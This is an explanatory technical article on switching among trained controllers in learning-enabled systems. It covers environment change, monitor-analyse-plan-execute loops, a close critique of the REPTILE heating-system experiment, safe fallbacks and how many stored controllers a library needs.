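# Model switching in learning-enabled systems: choosing among trained controllers and falling back safely while retraining

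## Why a system would switch between trained models

A learning-enabled system has at least one component that affects its behaviour and was learned from data rather than written as rules by a programmer. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a call for research proposals from the US National Science Foundation, gives nearly the same definition and lists healthcare, finance and autonomous machines among the areas that already use such systems.

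A controller is the part of a system that turns observations (speed, heading, room temperature) into actions (steering, braking, heating). Training fits a controller to the conditions it covered, but conditions change after deployment as roads freeze, motors wear out and summer follows winter. A system can cope by storing several trained controllers, changing to another when the active one stops working well, and keeping a safe one in reserve for when none of the others works. Software engineers call this change "model switching", where "model" means the trained controller.

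### Training a controller

Many trained controllers come from reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) describe it in terms of a state (the variables that describe the world at one moment), an action, and the dynamics (the rule that gives the next state from the current state and action). A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, which control engineers call a controller. A reward is a number that scores each step. A simulator is a program that computes the dynamics, so a failed trial uses computing time but doesn't wreck a car. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight.

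In *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning*, Gu, Chitta and colleagues (2026) rewarded a driving policy for progress along a planned path. They reduced the reward as the car strayed from the planned position, heading or speed, and deducted a fixed amount for a collision or for leaving the road. The policy needed 150 million steps of practice. Their detailed physics simulator ran at about two steps a second, so training in it would have taken more than two years. They instead fitted a fast dynamics model to eight hours of recorded driving and trained the policy in that model, which took about seven hours.

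The sum of rewards reflects only the conditions that the simulator includes, so the policy that scores best on simulated dry asphalt may well use all the grip that dry asphalt offers.

### When the environment changes

An environment change, for a controller, is a change after which the same action in the same state has a different result, or after which the machine reaches states that training never included. Vernade and colleagues work through a small case, a single robot joint whose angle θ obeys

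θ̈ + 2ζωθ̇ + ω²θ = u

where u is the push from the motor, ω (here 1) sets how fast the joint naturally swings, and ζ measures friction. Partway through, ζ drops from 10 to 0.1. The controller adds a correction kθ̇ to its push, which turns the friction term into (2ζω − k)θ̇, and the behaviour they want needs that bracket to equal 20. Before the change the right k is 0. After it, the right k is −19.8. A controller that kept its old setting would leave a friction term of 0.2 where 20 was the target, and the joint would go on swinging long after each command.

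A driving controller trained only on dry asphalt can fail on ice. Gu and colleagues put seven ice patches on a simulated 2.8-kilometre racing circuit and ran each controller ten times. The controllers trained only on asphalt finished the dry lap without difficulty, but on the icy lap they covered, on average, between 19% and 40% of the distance before losing control. Controllers also trained on ice averaged 59% and 83%. The distances varied widely (one asphalt-only controller averaged 29.6% with a standard deviation of 26.1), so the point where the car lost control was partly a matter of chance.

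A controller can fail because of a change that people would not think to monitor, so a switching rule based on an obvious condition such as weather can miss it. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) reports tests of a learned policy for a manoeuvre that starts in reverse. Rain, the most slippery weather tested, did not lower the pass rate, which was 22.6%, compared with 20.1% in clear and cloudy weather. But no trial passed when the manoeuvre began half a second after the simulator had placed the car on the road, most likely because the car was still settling on its suspension, a state missing from the training.

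Sometimes a system's environment changes without any visible sign. Balloch's *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2024) tests agents in small grid worlds where a yellow key opens a door until, without notice, only the blue key does, and the agent discovers the change when the yellow key fails. Performance often dropped at the change and recovered as the agents relearned the task, but when the change opened a shortcut, some learning methods never found it. Domberg and Schildbach's *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) describes a way to detect changes automatically. A learned dynamics model predicts the next 15 steps, and the system treats unusually large prediction errors as a sign of change. This method can detect a change only after the robot has encountered the new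 conditions.

Some changes in conditions matter less than one would guess. *SceneFactory* (2026) compared a driving policy trained on some wet roads and given information about the surface with one trained only on dry asphalt. On dry and moderately wet roads, the rates at which the two reached their goals differed by at most 0.8 percentage points, but they drove differently. In the wet, a measure of how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a crash fell from 37.1 to 27.8 for the first policy and rose from 50.2 to 58.7 for the second. In the worst conditions, the performance of both collapsed almost equally because there was too little grip for any policy to use, so switching to another stored controller would not have helped.

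### Four responses and their costs

Designers have broadly four options.

| Response | Time | Data | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train one controller to tolerate everything | All spent before deployment | Examples of every condition the designers expect | Cautious or wasteful behaviour on ordinary days; no cover for surprises |
| Keep updating the active controller | Minutes or longer after each change | Fresh experience of the changed environment | Mistakes on the real machine; loss of old skills |
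| Switch to a stored controller | Little for the swap itself, more for detection and choice | Training data for each stored controller, gathered in advance | A wrong choice, or nothing suitable in the library |
| Stop | As long as the condition lasts | None | An unfinished job; a stationary machine can be a hazard |

Some evidence favours a single tolerant controller over switching. The controllers that got furthest over the ice patches were single policies with no switch. When Gu and colleagues added a surface label to the policy's input, the distance covered by the better of the two policies fell from 83% of the circuit to 29%. They think the label tied the policy to the quirks of an imperfect dynamics model, whereas a policy without it had to react to what the car was doing, such as sliding sideways. The experiment did not test switching between separately trained controllers, so it does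 not show which approach is better. It does suggest that knowing the surface helps little if the behaviour stored for that surface came from a poor simulation.

However, a controller that tolerates a wide range of conditions can perform worse in easy ones. *Physical Imitation Learning* (2026) concerns robots whose elastic joints take over work from the motors. On flat ground, the policy trained there shifted 95% of the power to the joints, while the policy trained on the hardest terrain shifted 28%. Part of that gap comes from a training setting that pushed the flat-ground policy harder towards saving power. On difficult terrain, the flat-ground policy followed its commands less accurately. A tolerant controller also covers only the conditions its designers thought to include.

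Updating the active controller avoids that limit because the controller learns from the new environment. Adaptive control has done this since the 1960s for machines whose equations engineers roughly know. In the joint example above, such a method finds the new k while the joint keeps moving. Neural-network policies take longer. Siegert, Ghignone and Magno (2026), in *Continual-RL for Generalization in Autonomous Racing on the RoboRacer Platform*, moved a small racing car to a floor with 30% to 39% less grip than its training tracks. After 15 minutes of further training, it averaged 10.44 seconds a lap, against 10.97 for the better of two conventional controllers. A person held a safety button throughout. When the researchers started the update without stored data from past driving, performance collapsed after a few moments and the car drove as it had in early training. Keeping 5,000 old samples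 fixed this, but the policy forgot some of what it had learned before.

Domberg and Schildbach show the same process without much protection. When their model car first drove outside simulation, it moved jerkily, came too close to the walls and crashed. It needed about eight minutes of further learning before its driving became stable. Later they put socks on the rear wheels to reduce grip, which lowered the reward by about 20%. The car occasionally spun out in corners, and the policy settled on driving slightly slower. One simulated walking robot never recovered, and the procedure ended the attempt. They write that reinforcement learning still requires "making a mistake multiple times" before the policy stops repeating it, which is tolerable for a model car.

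With switching, a controller makes those mistakes earlier and in a safer place, such as in simulation or on a test track. Bringing a stored controller into use overwrites nothing, so the dry-road skills are intact when the ice melts. However, the stored controllers may not cover every situation. Domberg and Schildbach object that designs with a separate controller for each environment must train a new one from scratch for every new situation. That objection is fair where conditions are constantly new, but it has less force where they recur, as winters do. Domberg and Schildbach accept that designers can handle recurring, foreseeable changes more efficiently in advance, but for those changes they recommend one controller trained on many tasks rather than a library of controllers.

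Stopping needs no data or sophisticated method, and it is sometimes the right choice. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, suspended its service in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 November 2026 because of heavy rain and flooding, as CBS News reported in *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars had already caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets. Five days later the company paused rides ahead of a forecast storm, as ABC News reported in *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Stopping is safe for a car in a depot but not for one at a flooded junction. For a drone, stopping is itself a manoeuvre that some controller has to fly.

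None of these studies ran all four responses on one machine, so any ranking depends on a judgement about the particular job. Domberg and Schildbach contrast an inspection robot with a rover on another planet. With a damaged joint, the inspection robot only has to reach a safe spot and wait for a mechanic, while the rover has to keep learning despite the strain because nobody will come to repair it. A system can also combine responses by switching first, falling back to something safe if no stored controller works, and training a new one in the meantime.

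### The monitor, analyse, plan, execute loop

Any such combination needs a system to run it, and software engineers have a standard design for this, which Mahdavi Hezavehi (2025) sets out in *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems*. A self-adaptive system has two parts: a managed system that does the job, and a managing system that observes and changes the managed one. The managing system runs a loop of four functions, Monitor, Analyse, Plan and Execute, around a shared store of Knowledge, hence the name MAPE-K. Kephart and Chess (2003), working at IBM, described the loop in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* as a way for large computer installations to manage themselves.

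On the icy road, monitoring would collect wheel speeds, heading and position. Analysis compares the car's motion with what dry asphalt would produce and finds a mismatch. Planning picks a controller from the library, and execution gives it control of the steering. The knowledge store holds the library, any dynamics models that the analysis uses, and a record of where each controller has worked. Monitoring then continues with the new controller driving, so the loop can reverse a bad choice. Kephart and Chess envisioned a similar check for software upgrades, in which the system installs the new version, tests it, and returns to the old one if it finds errors.

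Swapping one component for another counts as self-adaptation under the definition in *Capturing Dependencies within Machine Learning via a Formal Process Model* (2022). According to the same paper, it was common practice by then to retrain a deployed model on new data and replace the old version. In *REPTILE* (2022), Corradini, Loreti and colleagues combined self-adaptation with retraining by adding a training module to the adaptation loop. The module needed about an hour to produce a new controller for a simulated heating system.

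Mahdavi Hezavehi finds that most methods for the loop's planning step weigh only the expected benefit of a change. Some also consider its drawbacks, such as the delay before it takes effect, and very few estimate the risk. That may be good enough for a server farm, but in a car halfway round a bend, the choice that is best on average may occasionally be disastrous. If the managing system also contains learned parts, it can fail for the same reason as the controller it manages. *Dealing with Drift of Adaptation Spaces in Learning-based Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) covers this case, in which new kinds of data appear that training could not have anticipated, and the system may have to fall back on a fail-safe strategy that performs less well.

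### Two older lines of work

Engineers were changing controllers long before controllers were trained on data. Early adaptive aircraft used gain scheduling, in which the controller's settings change with the flight condition. Later designs ran several candidate dynamics models side by side and selected the controller based on whichever model predicted best, a method called estimator-based supervision. A separate tradition, best known through the Simplex architecture, pairs a capable controller that engineers don't fully trust with a simpler one that they do, and adds a monitor that can take control away from the first. The hardest part is designing the monitor. Siegert and colleagues abandoned a filter of this kind on their racing car because it measured danger by the car's heading relative to the racing line, and a car sliding out of a corner can point exactly along that line.

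### Switching for fit and switching for economy

In software engineering, "model switching" can also mean changing models with quality of service (QoS), such as response time, in mind. *POLARIS* (2025) cites a work on "QoS-Aware Model Switching". A typical case would be an image-recognition service that switches to a smaller, faster model when requests pile up and returns to the more accurate one when they ease off. Saving energy is another common aim of self-adaptive software. Mahdavi Hezavehi's running example is a network of battery-powered sensors.

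Switching to save resources and switching for safety or fit look similar mechanically, but a poor choice can do more harm in the second case. When the purpose is economy, every candidate does the job acceptably, and a poor choice adds some delay or uses some extra battery until the next switch. Some candidates may not work at all, however, when the system is switching for safety or to suit new conditions, and trying one out could wreck the machine. A switching rule's record of saving electricity is therefore little evidence that it will work on an icy road.

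## One complete switching procedure, tested on a heating system

REPTILE, the framework in which Corradini and colleagues added a training module to the MAPE-K loop, covers the whole switching procedure. The system detects a change, tries a stored controller, checks the result, and trains a new controller if the stored one fails. Corradini and colleagues tested it in 2022 on a simulated room with heating and cooling. The test was small and never required choosing between several stored controllers, but it ran the other stages in order, so it is a good first example of how the parts fit together and where they can go wrong.

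### The six steps

REPTILE responds to what Corradini and colleagues call novelties. A novelty can be a change in the surroundings, such as the arrival of summer, or in the machine, such as a newly installed heater.

1. The system monitors the environment and adds its observations to the knowledge store.
2. It checks for a novelty and goes back to monitoring if it finds none. If the machine has a new device, the system enlarges the stored controllers so that they can operate it, and also goes back to monitoring. If the surroundings have changed, it scores every stored controller under the current conditions and selects the one that collects the most reward.
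3. It lets the selected controller run for n steps and observes it. The designers choose n to suit the application.
4. It checks whether the controller meets all the system's goals under the new conditions. If so, monitoring resumes. If not, the system sends an alarm to the maintenance staff, because nothing it has stored is good enough.
5. It trains a new controller on data from the new environment. Meanwhile it keeps the best available controller in charge, with the aim of maintaining a safe state.
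6. When training ends, it selects the new controller and returns to step 3 to observe it.

Step 2 ranks the stored controllers and picks the controller i with the largest total reward Rᵢ. It always picks one, even when every controller in the library is useless. Step 4 compares that controller with a fixed standard, such as a temperature range, and can reject it. Without step 4, the system would settle on the least bad controller and never start training.

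The ranking in step 2 is difficult because the system has to estimate what a controller would have earned while a different one was running. The procedure relies heavily on this estimate, since the system raises the alarm as soon as the selected controller fails, without trying the one ranked second. That is reasonable if the scores are accurate, but otherwise a good controller may go unused while the system spends an hour training a replacement. Step 5 could still bring that controller into use, because the system keeps selecting the best one it has, but none of the six steps cancels the training if that controller works.

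The procedure also does not limit the number of retraining attempts. A new controller that fails its observation period triggers another alarm and more training. If the data or the reward is at fault, the next controller will probably fail too, and only the person who receives the alarm can stop the cycle.

### The simulated room

The room has a heater, a cooler and a window, and the controller decides how to use them every fifteen minutes. It aims to keep the indoor temperature between 18 and 22 °C, which Corradini and colleagues call the comfort zone. An intermediate zone lies outside this range, and a danger zone lies beyond that. The reward is piecewise, meaning that its formula depends on the range the temperature falls in, and the controller earns the most by keeping the room in the comfort zone.

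The controller is a deep Q-network, a neural network that takes the current state and estimates, for each possible action, the discounted sum of rewards that would follow. The controller chooses the action with the highest estimate. At the start of training the estimates are meaningless, so the controller has to experiment. It takes a random action with probability ε and the action with the highest estimate otherwise. Corradini and colleagues started with ε at 1, which makes every action random, and lowered it as training went on.

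The first controller trained for winter over 600 episodes (practice runs), which took about an hour on a laptop. In winter weather it kept the room in the comfort zone by adjusting the heater, and it never used the cooler or the window. It must have tried the cooler at random during training, but only in cold weather, when cooling would seldom have earned a reward, so it had no experience from which to learn when cooling helps.

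Corradini and colleagues used real hourly outdoor temperatures. They repeated each value to fill the quarter-hours in between, so the simulated outdoor temperature stays constant for an hour and then jumps.

REPTILE makes forecasts with ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average), a standard statistical method that predicts a series from its own past. In a common version, it works with the change from one value to the next, dₜ = xₜ − xₜ₋₁, and assumes that

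dₜ = c + a₁dₜ₋₁ + … + aₚdₜ₋ₚ + eₜ + b₁eₜ₋₁ + … + b_q eₜ₋q

Here eₜ is the part of the latest change that the method could not predict, and the earlier e's are its past errors. Fitting the method to data means finding the values of c, the a's and the b's that make the errors small. A method like this can extend a warming trend a few steps ahead, but it can't predict an event that leaves no trace in the series beforehand, such as a heater breakdown.

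REPTILE can detect a novelty early, when a forecast enters the danger zone, or late, when a room has already spent an hour in the intermediate zone. Corradini and colleagues present REPTILE as proactive, meaning that it acts before a problem occurs, and that description depends on early detection.

### A winter controller in summer

To expose the system to a novelty, Corradini and colleagues ran the winter controller in summer weather, with outdoor temperatures from 20 to 40 °C. The system detected the problem at step 15 through the late trigger. It looked for new devices, found none, and turned to its library, which contained a single controller. Corradini and colleagues had prepared that controller to earn a high enough reward for the system to select it, although it could not bring the room back to a comfortable temperature.

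The observation period lasted three steps. At step 18 the indoor temperature was still out of range, and the furthest of three forecast points lay in the danger zone. The system sent its alarm and began to train a new controller for summer. Training again took 600 episodes and about an hour. Once the new controller took over, the temperature returned to the comfort zone.

So the check in step 4 worked. The system selected a controller that could not do the job, detected the failure and replaced it. A system that relied on the reward ranking alone would have kept that controller. The evidence for proactive behaviour is much weaker. The late trigger detected the problem first, and the room was already too warm when the forecast reached the danger zone at step 18. The run therefore does not show how much time the forecasts might save or how often they would raise a false alarm.

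The result also comes from a single run. Corradini and colleagues did not repeat the test with other weather or compare the procedure with an ordinary thermostat, which would have been an interesting baseline in a room this simple.

### How long three steps last

The length of the observation period has to be inferred from the paper's timings, which are ambiguous. If twelve steps make up the hour that the room may spend in the intermediate zone, each step is five minutes and the three-step observation period is fifteen. The controller acts every fifteen minutes, so the system would have judged it on about one action. But a step could instead be fifteen minutes, the interval between the outdoor temperatures.

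| | If a step is 5 minutes | If a step is 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the hour before the late trigger | 12 | 4 |
| Time from the start to detection at step 15 | 1 hour 15 minutes | 3 hours 45 minutes |
| Length of the three-step observation period | 15 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Controller actions in that period | About 1 | About 3 |

The five-minute reading seems slightly more likely, because Corradini and colleagues mention the fifteen minutes between actions right after the three steps, as if to explain the number. They may have meant something else.

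On either reading, the observation period is short for a room, because air, walls and furniture take time to cool. A competent summer controller that inherits an overheated room could still be outside the comfort zone after fifteen minutes with the cooler at full power. The system would then reject it and spend an hour training another. In this test the system was right to reject the controller, but Corradini and colleagues had made sure that the controller would fail, and almost any observation period would have led to the same decision. To find out whether three steps are enough, they would also have needed to test a working controller and see whether the system kept it.

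Step 6 sends the newly trained controller back to step 3, so the procedure as written also rejects that controller if it needs more than n steps to cool the room. The choice of n has to balance this risk against the harm a bad controller can do during those n steps.

### A new heater

Corradini and colleagues also tested a change in the machine by plugging in a heater with different power settings (50, 200, 250 and 400 watts). The system enlarged its network to handle two additional actions. The surroundings also changed, from summer to winter weather. Retraining again took about an hour, after which the indoor temperature stayed in the comfort zone.

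However, the new controller got there in an odd way, repeatedly opening and closing the window while turning the heating up and down. Corradini and colleagues suspect that it needed more training. The reward was still swinging widely when training stopped, which supports this explanation. The fixed 600 episodes of training had been enough for the earlier controllers but apparently not for this one.

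This matters for step 4 because a goal check only catches failures that the goals cover. If the only goal is a temperature between 18 and 22 °C, a controller that heats the room with the window open passes. In a real building, the owner would discover the problem from the energy bill or a worn-out window motor. Checking whether the reward has settled before a controller leaves training would be an easy extra safeguard.

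### A library of one

Corradini and colleagues conclude that switching and retraining both seem to work well in their example. That is fair for retraining, at least in this one case, but it overstates the evidence for switching. The library held only one candidate, which they had set up to fail, so the system had hardly any choice to make. Switching to a newly trained controller did restore comfort. This shows that the system can replace one controller with another during operation, but not that it can find the right one among several.

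A small extension would have tested this. After the summer run, the system could have held both a winter and a summer controller. If the weather had then turned cold, a working switching rule should have brought back the winter controller within minutes, without any training. The experiment with the new heater did move from summer to winter, but Corradini and colleagues deliberately led the system to retrain there, and an old winter controller would not have accounted for the new heater anyway.

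Other systems reuse their stored controllers, an ability the REPTILE test left out. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory* (2026) describes several that keep a separate policy for each context, a set of conditions under which the environment behaves in a particular way. One of these systems, MBCD, learns a group of dynamics models and uses them to detect context changes while limiting the rate of false alarms. It trains a new policy for each new context and returns to an earlier policy when an old context comes back.

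### Where the summer data came from

The new controller trained in an hour by practising in a dynamics model that was already in the knowledge store and included summer information. Corradini and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that the quality of a new controller depends on the quality of the dynamics model, but they leave open how a system would build such a model from a small amount of data. In a building that has never been through a summer, the system would first have to collect data while the room was too hot, and the total delay could be days instead of an hour.

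*An End-to-End Relearning Framework for Building Energy Optimization* (Naug, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2025) describes a system that controls the air temperature in a simulated building with five zones. The system fits a straight line to its recent reward values and starts relearning when the line slopes downwards, explains more than 65% of the variation, and has a p-value below 0.05.

The system then updates its dynamics models with the latest 18 to 36 hours of measurements from the building, depending on the type of change. Other learned models forecast the weather two or three days ahead. The controller trains in a simulation of this forecast period, with ten copies running in parallel. Just after a sudden change, an 18-hour buffer will still contain mostly data from the old conditions. A few hours of new data could also erase what the dynamics models learned earlier. Naug and colleagues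 reduce this risk with a technique that discourages large changes to the parts of a network that mattered for earlier data.

The system first trained on three months of data and then ran through a simulated year of Nashville weather, with added changes in occupancy and in the temperatures occupants requested. It detected 75 changes. In the week after each one, it used less energy than a standard set of building-control rules and than two reinforcement learning methods that learned directly from the building. It also adapted in 60% to 80% less time than those two methods. It kept occupants about as comfortable as a planning method that used regularly updated dynamics models.

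This is considerably stronger evidence for retraining than one summer run with the data supplied. But the system has no library of old controllers. The number of relearning phases stayed roughly constant over the year, which Naug and colleagues take as a sign that the system retained little from one change to the next. When a warm spell returned, it had to learn again. Stored controllers could save some of that work, so the two designs would complement each other. REPTILE can store old controllers, and the later system can produce the dynamics models that REPTILE was given.

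*Adapting to Change* (2025) compares ways to keep a building's dynamics model up to date as the weather changes, owners renovate, and occupants' habits shift. A model trained from scratch on data from only one pattern of occupancy did much worse when the pattern changed, while methods that started from a more general model were hardly affected. Errors on summer data also fell over time as the models kept learning, which suggests that predictions are poorest in the first summer, when a system like REPTILE would need them to train its first summer controller.

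### Control during the hour of training

While the new controller trained, REPTILE's procedure kept the best available controller running. The stated purpose was to maintain a safe state, but "best available" means only that no other stored controller had a higher reward. In the test, this controller had failed its check minutes earlier. The forecast then showed the room heading for the danger zone, and training the new controller would take an hour.

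The procedure does not limit what the controller may do during that hour. Corradini and colleagues did not verify any controller for safety or require the library to contain a safe one. For a room, an obvious remedy is a simple thermostat that turns on the cooler above 22 °C and the heater below 18 °C. It might waste energy, but engineers can predict its behaviour in any weather, and it would not depend on a reward score. A design that falls back on the library's highest-scoring controller, instead of one whose safety someone has checked in advance, has no protection when none of the library's controllers can handle the conditions.

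More recent building controllers put the protection outside the learned part. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller that sets the position of chilled-water valves within fixed safety limits. No learned component can loosen these limits, so they would apply to an old, new or failing controller. Each night the system trains an updated controller on the building's own records and scores it with four measures that don't rely on a dynamics model before replacing the previous version.

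Ali and colleagues also roll out their controller more cautiously than REPTILE, which in step 6 puts a new controller in charge of the room as soon as its training ends. Their learned controller runs in shadow mode on 104 units, where it calculates valve positions but doesn't set them. They also replayed sixty days of records and concluded that the controller was fit to take over, but they add that only a trial in which it moves the valves can establish whether it would outperform the existing controls. REPTILE did test its new controller in charge of a room, although only in simulation, and the temperature came down.

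Naug and colleagues likewise think their design needs safety measures before it can run a real building. They list default safety logic, constant monitoring of comfort and plans for the loss of sensor data.

### Later work by REPTILE's authors

Corradini and colleagues do not seem to have developed REPTILE further. As of October 2025, the page for Marco Piangerelli, one of the four authors, in the online computer science bibliography dblp lists REPTILE only as a preprint and includes no successor. Several of Piangerelli's later publications, including one with Corradini from 2025, concern drift, which is change over time in the data a learned system receives. That work is relevant to noticing a novelty but not to choosing or checking a controller.

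dblp's *Michele Loreti*, with entries up to 2024, has no successor either. Loreti's later work includes methods to measure how well programs cope with unpredictable environments. In 2026 Loreti returned to self-adaptive software with Cámara, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues in *Ubi-AAL* (2026), which sets out a shared test problem about technology that helps people live independently at home. It is a separate project, and the experiment with several seasons and several stored controllers is still missing from REPTILE's record.

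## Building the library of trained models

REPTILE's test library held only one controller. A working library needs several. Because a good switching rule can't make up for a poor library, designers have to decide carefully which conditions to train for, how many controllers to keep, and what to record about each one.

### What to store with each controller

A neural network's weights don't show which conditions it works in, so each entry needs a record of its training conditions, such as the range of road grip, payload or outdoor temperature. *LEVER* (Vitenko, Ibrahim and Amer-Yahia, 2026) stores a machine-searchable text description of each policy's training objective and environment, along with the reward function, recorded runs, and the policy's estimates of how good each action is in each state.

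Many designs, including estimator-based supervision, also store a dynamics model with each controller.

Each model's entry should also include its test results, even bad ones. Vitenko and colleagues kept a strong, an average and a weak version from every training run, partly because the program that ranks their policies needs examples of poor performance to learn from.

Each library entry should also list the states in which the controller is safe. A controller trained on ice may hold a car steady at 40 km/h but fail to recover one that is already sliding sideways. The strongest record of this kind is an invariant set, a set of states that the system never leaves under that controller once it starts inside. Proving such properties for a neural network takes a lot of work, so designers may settle for a simpler rule about when the controller may run.

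Pearce, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Runtime Interchange for Adaptive Re-use of Intelligent Cyber-Physical System Controllers*, built a library around such rules. Their example is a small autonomous racing car whose steering network had already passed a formal check that it would not hit the walls of an empty track. The network could not brake, and the car always drove at full throttle. They added controllers for braking, swerving and following, and grouped them into three modes:

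- Normal mode combines the steering network with full throttle. The car may use it only while the nearest object ahead is more than 1.2 distance units away. After a closer reading, the mode becomes available again only after six clear readings in a row, so a single noisy measurement can't bring it back.
- Cautious mode combines the same steering network with a controller that keeps a distance from the object ahead. It is for distances between 0.6 and 1.2 units, and only if the braking it proposes is hard enough to avoid a crash.
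- Stopping mode combines a swerving rule with steady braking, for any object within 1.2 units.

These rules define where a controller is acceptable but don't rank the controllers, so when two modes are acceptable at once, the procedure may pick either.

Pearce and colleagues also had to manage the distance-keeping controller's memory, which accumulates past errors. Running the controller with no car ahead would fill that memory with meaningless values, so the system freezes the memory until the readings make sense again. The library entry for any controller with a memory needs a similar instruction.

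Pearce and colleagues ran 1,000 trials in each setting. With one car and two pedestrians, the crash rate fell from 53.0% to zero. With three cars and two pedestrians, it fell from 85.5% to 0.6%. Checking the rules added 2.2% to the computing time. The comparison overstates the benefit of switching, because the original car could not slow down and much of the improvement must have come from giving it brakes. They acknowledge that the designers have to know every mode in advance.

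### Covering an unknown gain with 21 controllers

A library covers its environment if it has at least one adequate controller for every condition the designers expect. Anderson, Brinsmead and colleagues (2000), in *Multiple Model Adaptive Control, Part 1*, worked out when a finite number of controllers can do this. Suppose the unknown condition is a number λ in a closed, bounded range, and the machine's behaviour changes continuously with λ. A controller designed for one value of λ then also works in a small interval around it, and the Heine–Borel theorem guarantees that finitely many of these intervals cover the whole range.

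In their example, λ is a gain, the factor by which a machine multiplies its input, and it lies somewhere between 1 and 40:

P(λ) = λ(s − 1) / ((s + 1)(s − 2))

Here s is the variable control engineers use to describe behaviour over time. The factor s − 2 makes the machine unstable, so its output grows without limit unless a suitable controller keeps it bounded.

Earlier work had found by trial and error that 21 controllers were enough. Controller i is designed for the gain λᵢ = 1.2^(i−1), so the gains run from 1 to about 38.3. All 21 share the same design, with the output divided by λᵢ. When controller i runs on a machine with gain λ, the feedback is λ/λᵢ times as strong as intended. Only this ratio matters, so every controller tolerates the same percentage error in the gain. Anderson and colleagues assigned each one the gains from λᵢ/√1.2 to λᵢ√1.2, or roughly 9% either side of λᵢ.

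| Controller | Designed for gain | Range covered | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 to 1.10 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 2.49 | 2.27 to 2.73 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 6.19 | 5.65 to 6.78 | 1.1 |
| 16 | 15.40 | 14.1 to 16.9 | 2.8 |
| 21 | 38.34 | 35.0 to 42.0 | 7.0 |

Each controller covers a range of gains whose top is 1.2 times its bottom, so N controllers can cover the gains from 1 to 40 only if 1.2^N ≥ 40. This requires N ≥ ln 40 / ln 1.2 ≈ 20.2, so the library needs 21 controllers. With equal steps it would need 195, because every step would have to be 0.2 wide to suit the bottom of the range, where one controller covers only the gains from 1 to 1.2. Geometric spacing suits any uncertainty about scale, where a 10% error matters equally at every size.

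To check the spacing, Anderson and colleagues used the Vinnicombe distance, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how differently two machines behave under feedback. A controller that stabilizes one machine also stabilizes another if the distance between the machines is smaller than the controller's stability margin on the first. The distance from each design gain to the edges of its range stayed between 0.035 and 0.046, so the 21 values are evenly spread by this measure. The last ten controllers did not pass this simple test because their margins were too small. Anderson and colleagues also used a finer test that compares distance with margin separately at each frequency. The ratios were at most 0.62, and any ratio below 1 guarantees stability.

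That guarantee covers only stability. The same paper has a stricter condition that keeps performance close to the design value, and it requires the ratio to be below a limit of at most 0.5. The 21 ratios run from 0.51 to 0.62, so none meets this condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the controllers may still perform well across their ranges, though the calculation doesn't prove it.

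Anderson and colleagues also describe how to place the controllers one at a time. The designer starts at the lowest gain and finds the highest design value whose controller still handles it. The designer then finds the highest gain that controller can handle, chooses the next design value so that the new controller's range begins there, and repeats this until the whole range of gains is covered. Designers could do the same with trained controllers by testing each one in simulation until it fails, though they would get test evidence rather than a proof.

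### When no finite library is enough

Each additional independent unknown multiplies the number of controllers needed. If one unknown gain requires 21 controllers, a grid over two requires 441 and a grid over three requires 9,261.

For some kinds of uncertainty, no finite library is enough. Suppose the designers know only that the machine's response stays within some distance of a reference, and that it may deviate up or down independently at every frequency. At m frequencies there are 2^m combinations of deviations. If the allowed deviation is so large that no controller can handle both the upward and the downward case, each combination needs its own controller, and the number of controllers grows without limit as more frequencies are considered. Anderson and colleagues get a finite library by assuming that the machine's response dies away over time and weakens at high frequencies, as it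 does in most physical systems. Designers therefore need to describe how the environment can vary before they can work out how many controllers the library needs.

Another way out is to stop insisting on full coverage. Ge, Lanier and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Policy Committees for Effective Personalization in MDPs with Diverse Tasks*, define a library of K policies as an (ε, 1 − δ)-cover if, for a task τ drawn at random,

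max over stored policies π of V(π, τ) ≥ V*(τ) − ε, with probability at least 1 − δ

V(π, τ) is the expected total reward of policy π on task τ, and V*(τ) is the highest that any policy could achieve. In words, all but a fraction δ of tasks have a stored policy whose expected total reward is within ε of V*(τ).

In one example, five tasks require running at speeds of 10, 12, 20, 22 and 100, and a policy succeeds if it comes within 1 of the target speed. Three policies, at speeds 11, 21 and 100, cover all five tasks. If the library can hold only two, k-means, a common grouping method that minimizes total squared distance, would place one policy at 100 and the other at 16, the mean of the remaining four speeds. Those two policies cover only one task, while policies at 11 and 21 cover four. A library with limited room therefore does better to leave out the outlier than to use a policy that averages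 the other tasks.

Ge and colleagues prove that when tasks have many parameters, no efficient algorithm can come close to the best placement of even a single policy unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. When tasks have few parameters, their algorithm reaches about 63% of the best possible coverage, minus a sampling error.

Three-policy libraries trained on 30 simulated robot-arm tasks succeeded in 60% of attempts on 20 different tasks, after a short trial phase to pick the best policy for each. The best alternative, a single network with several expert parts, succeeded in 44%. This is decent evidence for using several specialized policies instead of one general policy when tasks differ a lot. However, once the library covered all the training tasks, adding policies left each with fewer tasks to learn from, and performance on new tasks fell.

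### Why more candidates make selection slower

A larger library also takes longer to search. Ge and colleagues run every policy for the same number of episodes in their trial phase, so trying 20 policies takes ten times as long as trying two.

Sun and Jadbabaie (2026), in *Online Learning for Supervisory Switching Control*, study the harder case in which the machine never resets between trials and some candidates make it unstable. For linear systems, their procedure finds the matching controller among N candidates in a number of steps that grows as N log² N, compared with N² for their earlier method. By these formulas, doubling a library from 21 controllers to 42 roughly triples the search time with the new method and quadruples it with the old one.

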